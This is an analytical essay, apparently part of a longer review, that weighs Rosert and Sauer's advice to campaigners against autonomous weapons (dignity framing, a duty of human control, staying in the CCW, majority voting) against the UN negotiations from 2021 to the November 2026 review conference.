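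Sauer's position became less absolute. In 2019 he and Rosert had called it unacceptable "under any circumstances" to delegate the decision to kill to algorithms. In 2021 Sauer allowed that a frigate under mass attack by missiles, and perhaps by crewed aircraft, might rely on autonomous defensive fire even though this could endanger a pilot. This exception is sensible, but negotiators would have to agree on its limits, which they cannot derive from dignity alone.

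Appeals to dignity may move the public. Sauer cites the campaign's own polling, in which opposition to autonomous weapons rose from 56 percent worldwide in 2016 to 61 percent in 2018, with majorities opposed even in the United States, China and Russia. People objected mainly because they felt such weapons crossed a moral line. Even Sharkey grants that an appeal to dignity can provoke a "strong visceral response".

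Still, answering a poll takes little effort, and Rosert's napalm case gives reason for doubt, since protests began only after a description of one burned person. In their 2020 article, Rosert and Sauer themselves say that an effective framing should be simple, concrete and emotional. Dignity is emotional but not very concrete. It is probably more useful in a debate with diplomats, where the argument still holds if the technology improves, than for drawing attention to an issue without visible victims.

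### Requiring human control

Rosert and Sauer also advise campaigners to ask for a duty instead of a ban. States would have to keep meaningful human control over selecting and attacking targets, whatever weapon they used. Nobody would first need to decide which machines belong to a forbidden category, and the rule would also cover machines not yet built.

Rosert had made the case in 2017 in *How to Regulate Autonomous Weapons*, a short paper for the Frankfurt peace research institute PRIF on steps to make meaningful human control a principle of international humanitarian law. The phrase was already in use. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the British group Article 36 with putting it at the centre of the debate, and note that the general demand for human control found supporters across the spectrum of opinion. In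 2014, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, had examined the phrase's strengths and weaknesses as a frame for the talks. This part of the advice encouraged a change that the campaign had already begun to make, and the campaign included a positive obligation in its 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty.

Horowitz and Macdonald had already objected in 2017 that asking for "meaningful" control only moves the argument from the definition of an autonomous weapon to the definition of "meaningful". A government could say, for example, that careful programming before launch is enough control.

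Sauer replies that no single standard could suit every weapon. A military attack runs through a series of steps, from finding and tracking a target to selecting and engaging it, and the human role in those steps can reasonably vary. A frigate's defensive system might fire at incoming missiles by itself for short periods on the open sea and still count as under human control, because its designers and crew have limited what it can do. But when a tank fires in a city, a person who understands the situation should trigger every shot. Sauer suggests that governments first agree on common language, then study particular weapons and situations together, and finally set minimum standards for weapon design and rules for use.

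This is a convincing account of what control could mean, but it replaces a short demand with a long technical negotiation. It also gives up an advantage of the approach to cluster munitions, which required anyone who wanted an exception to argue for it. Under a general duty of control, each government would first judge its own weapons and would very likely find them acceptable. Sauer's minimum standards could limit that freedom, but governments would have to agree on the details, which could easily revive the old dispute over definitions.

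The advice is still sound on balance. A ban on a category that nobody can define would leave at least as much room for evasion as a requirement for human control, and more governments were willing to endorse human control than a ban. Rosert and Sauer noted, though, that many of these governments supported it only in words.

### Staying in the CCW and voting

By 2019 frustrated campaigners were talking publicly about leaving the CCW, as the opponents of landmines and cluster munitions had done. Rosert and Sauer thought leaving would be premature. Sweden and France had led on blinding lasers, Canada on landmines and Norway on cluster munitions, but no comparable government had taken the lead on autonomous weapons. Canada and Norway were fairly quiet. The 30 supporters came mainly from the Global South, and Austria was the only EU member among them.

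The number of declared supporters does not prove the point by itself, since Norway began its separate talks on cluster munitions with few. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge this, but reply that Norway's supporters included several European middle powers and that support was clearly growing. Their case against leaving therefore depends mostly on who the supporters were. That seems right for 2020, but a willing government could have changed the situation quickly, as Norway did.

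Rosert and Sauer proposed changing the CCW's voting procedure instead. Rosert sets out the details in IFSH's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021). She explains that the CCW decides by consensus out of habit. In 1980 the delegates could not agree on how to vote, so they adopted the convention without a vote, and later conferences treated this as a precedent. In 1995 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs advised that the failure to decide had created no rule and that the conference was free to choose another procedure. In Rosert's reading, a majority of member states could make this change. She would keep consensus as the goal but let two-thirds of the members adopt a text if consensus failed.

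Rosert wants to save the CCW because a separate treaty tends to gather governments that already agree. In a common forum, opponents keep hearing the arguments and may gradually change their positions. The United States' change of mind on blinding lasers is an encouraging example, although it happened under the consensus rule and the weapon was of modest value. She also fears that another failure would damage the CCW's reputation so badly that members would stop expecting results.

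Military powers might leave the CCW once others could outvote them. Rosert concedes that states are more likely to comply with rules that everyone has accepted. Horowitz and Macdonald doubted that China or Russia would obey any convention on autonomous weapons if they believed they needed such weapons. An outvoted government could also stay in the CCW but refuse to join the new protocol, which would then be much like a separate treaty. If outvoted governments left altogether, Rosert's hope of persuading them would be lost.

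In Rosert's favour, negotiating by consensus had not brought these powers closer to binding rules, and a credible threat of a vote might have made them bargain, as it did with hesitant governments in the Oslo Process. Rosert and Sauer also credit the landmine treaty with influencing states that never joined it, so a rule can have some effect without the consent of every major military power.

A more immediate problem was that the thirty states supporting a ban were far fewer than two-thirds of the CCW's members. The lack of support that made it premature to leave the CCW would therefore also have defeated a ban in a vote. A duty of human control had better prospects, because the large group of non-aligned countries had said that it wanted new international law. The voting reform thus made most sense if the campaign also sought this duty instead of a ban.

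Sauer was less attached to the CCW than Rosert was. In 2021 he expected little more from it than a political declaration or a collection of good practices, and he thought the talks might collapse. He argued that even then, governments would have learned about the problem there and begun to form a norm, which another body could later turn into law.

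## 2021 to 2026: how the advice has fared in the UN talks

The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, was the first test of the advice to stay in that forum. Many governments wanted a ban, but Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots*, lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents. Any one of them could block a decision. The conference gave the expert group a modest task, to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022).

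Two years later the members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Diplomats use "instrument" for any formal text, binding or not, so governments that rejected a treaty could work on the same draft as those that wanted one. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group and kept revising a "rolling text" between sessions. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

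### A duty of human control

Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to demand a duty of human control instead of a ban. The campaign and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) now ask for both. Since 2021 the ICRC has wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on the July 2026 draft, backs a ban on using autonomous weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also backs the draft's requirement of "human judgement and control".

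The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, takes a similar position. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) makes "meaningful human control over weapons systems" a condition of holding anyone accountable. In *Box IV* (2026), it asked the experts to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from another part of the draft, because this wording made the measures that followed look optional.

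The experts' drafts also combined the two approaches. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a version from November 2024 that barred systems without context-appropriate human control and judgement. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still paired prohibitions with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". On the last day of the talks, however, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", according to the automatic UN transcript. If the final text uses that word order, a government could argue that only the judgement has to be human.

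Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia went further a few days later, at the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate called human control important for complying with the law, but said each state should decide what form it takes. Horowitz and Macdonald warned in 2017 that governments would shift their disagreement to what "meaningful" means, and they were largely right.

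Negotiators have also had to define a forbidden category, which a duty of control was supposed to spare them. Paragraph 25 of the report covers any combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In den Bosch told delegates that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. That deals with one difficulty Rosert and Sauer had raised, since a weapon with an autonomous mode can fall under the definition even if its crew rarely uses that mode.

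The lawyer Aurel Sari describes other difficulties with the wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which in Sari's reading left out things that help a weapon but aren't necessary to it, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The adopted version covers components "operating together". In a network of sensors and launchers, the parts that find, check and strike a target may change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance exactly which of them make up the weapon. Sari expects such questions to come back in any negotiations. Türkiye called the definition merely descriptive. Governments may have been able to agree on it because it does not yet bind them to anything.

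Still, the campaign and the ICRC demand a duty of control, as Rosert and Sauer recommended, and the experts wrote a weak one into their text alongside prohibitions. This overlap doesn't show that Rosert and Sauer influenced them. The campaign had begun to move toward this demand before the pair's main article appeared, and the ICRC cites its own legal analysis and UN documents in its paper. Sauer may have had some influence through his ties to the campaign.

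### Dignity and the missing victims

Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to put human dignity ahead of the danger to civilians, but diplomats have not done so. When in den Bosch presented the adopted elements, he listed the definition, humanitarian law and its prohibitions, human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility, but did not mention dignity.

The appeal to human dignity has done better outside the negotiations. The campaign's website, including the page Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, has a section on "digital dehumanisation", or how technology "reduces human value". This resembles Rosert and Sauer's objection that a machine turns the person it kills into a data point. But the same site sums up the campaign's policy as a call for new law "to ensure human control over force", so the campaign demands human control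 and dignity is one of its reasons. Moral language is also common in public appeals. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes a warning that the world is "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would come closest to protecting dignity in law, because it would cover soldiers too. The July draft contained no such ban, and it no longer included an earlier clause that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The ICRC asked for both rules. It argued that the weapons might kill fighters who were wounded or surrendering, that police might adopt them, and that armed groups might get hold of them, but it did not base its case on dignity.

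The text became weaker in the final week. Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported, citing two diplomatic sources, that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Austria complained afterwards that the group had lost "important paragraphs". In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but thought it was enough to start negotiating.

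Even the July draft would have allowed a machine that reliably hits only soldiers, the result Rosert and Sauer had feared. So campaigners have taken up the recommendation on dignity, but the experts have not. A stronger appeal to dignity might not have saved the missing clauses. Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for any new prohibition and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, which suggests that it objected to much more than the framing.

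Rosert and Sauer also noted in 2020 that campaigners had no victims to show. Years of drone warfare have changed that less than one might expect. The advocacy group Future of Life Institute asserts in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". A more cautious Associated Press report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), cites activists as saying that drones able to strike independently have been deployed in select instances, and adds that there has been no widespread rollout.

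Even where the technology is in use, it is hard to tell who or what made the decision. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes the attack of 1 June 2025, in which 117 Ukrainian drones struck Russian bomber bases. People chose the targets, but once a drone had locked on, it could finish the attack without a radio link. A photograph of the damage would not show whether a person or the drone had completed the attack. Investigators examining a civilian's death would have the same problem unless they could recover the drone's records or the army that launched it explained how it worked.

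So the harm is probably real, but it is not yet visible in the way that mattered in Rosert's napalm study. "Killer robots" is a familiar phrase, as "napalm" was, but no description of a person whom a machine selected and killed has yet had the effect of the 1952 report on a napalm victim.

### New York and the search for a new Norway

The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, took up autonomous weapons in 2023. Resolution 78/241 passed that December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Resolution 79/62 passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and set up consultations in New York in 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records that In den Bosch briefed those consultations on the Geneva talks. A resolution in late 2025 again won more than 150 votes, and 163 countries supported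 another on 29 October 2026, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. A government can vote for more discussion without wanting binding rules, and the campaign counted only 98 states in favour of a binding instrument in November 2026. American policy has also hardened on the related subject of military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for a resolution in 2024 but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in voting against a similar one in 2025.

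Military AI in general may distract from autonomous weapons, which in Rosert's terms would be a permissive effect. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that policymakers used to discuss military AI mainly through autonomous weapons, but have given increasing attention to the wider subject since 2023. The wider debate could also bring in governments that had ignored both subjects.

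UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. By March, Robert in den Bosch was saying that the deadline would realistically be missed, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

No government appears to have announced talks outside the CCW by the end of the November 2026 meeting, as Norway did for cluster munitions in 2006. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama came closest to doing so. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they jointly proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Three of the seven are EU members, whereas in 2020 Austria was the only EU member calling for a ban. However, the seven wanted to negotiate inside the CCW, as did the ministers and UN officials who met in New York that September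 at a forum co-sponsored by six governments.

### The decision of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Besides the seven countries' plan, delegates had a slower one from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on the subject, with 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, says that early in the week a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028.

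Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account of the closed negotiations is detailed and fits the agency reports. By Thursday evening, he writes, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed to understand, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

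The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but only if a later CCW meeting agreed, again by consensus. According to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might fall short. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate" without a clear path to binding law.

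The members have moved a little since 2021. The object of the verb "elaborate" has changed from "possible measures" to "an instrument". That is slow progress for five years of work, and the consensus rule explains much of it. Russia only had to wait while the majority kept giving up parts of its own proposal. Sauer's low expectations of the CCW in 2021 still look reasonable.

Rosert recommended letting two-thirds of the members adopt a text when consensus failed, but this has not been taken up. Løvold's account of the final night mentions no call for a vote, and the new mandate repeats the words "by consensus". In 2020 the idea had too few states behind it, but now there are nearly enough. Two-thirds of the CCW's 128 members is 86, and the campaign counts 98 states that want a binding instrument, though some of those may not belong to the CCW. On Rosert's reading of the rules, a simple majority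 could change the voting procedure. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 members ready to negotiate on the experts' text, one more than a simple majority.

States that want a treaty may still be unwilling to outvote the United States and Russia. Some of the 66 presumably value the consensus rule because it protects them on other subjects. But nobody has tested whether threatening a vote would make Russia bargain, and the November result is the best argument so far for trying.

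Governments followed the warning against leaving the CCW more closely than the rest of the advice, though they may not have read it. Staying had some benefits. Support for binding rules grew from 30 states seeking a ban to 98 seeking an instrument of some kind, and the members now share a draft that another forum could use. Rosert had also hoped that opponents would change their minds if they kept hearing the arguments, but the major military powers have shown little sign of that. In September 2026, Russia described its position as unchanged. The United Kingdom, an opponent in 2021, warmly welcomed the experts' report but spoke of a new mandate with broad support, not a treaty.

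Campaigners have begun to give up on the forum. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, asked frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard", and Løvold also wants them to move it elsewhere. The reasons Rosert and Sauer gave for waiting have weakened, since supporters are no longer few or almost all from outside Europe. Talks elsewhere still lack a government willing to host and pay for them. Russia, which called discussion in other forums "counterproductive", would very probably stay away, but under the new mandate it can also block a binding protocol within the current forum.
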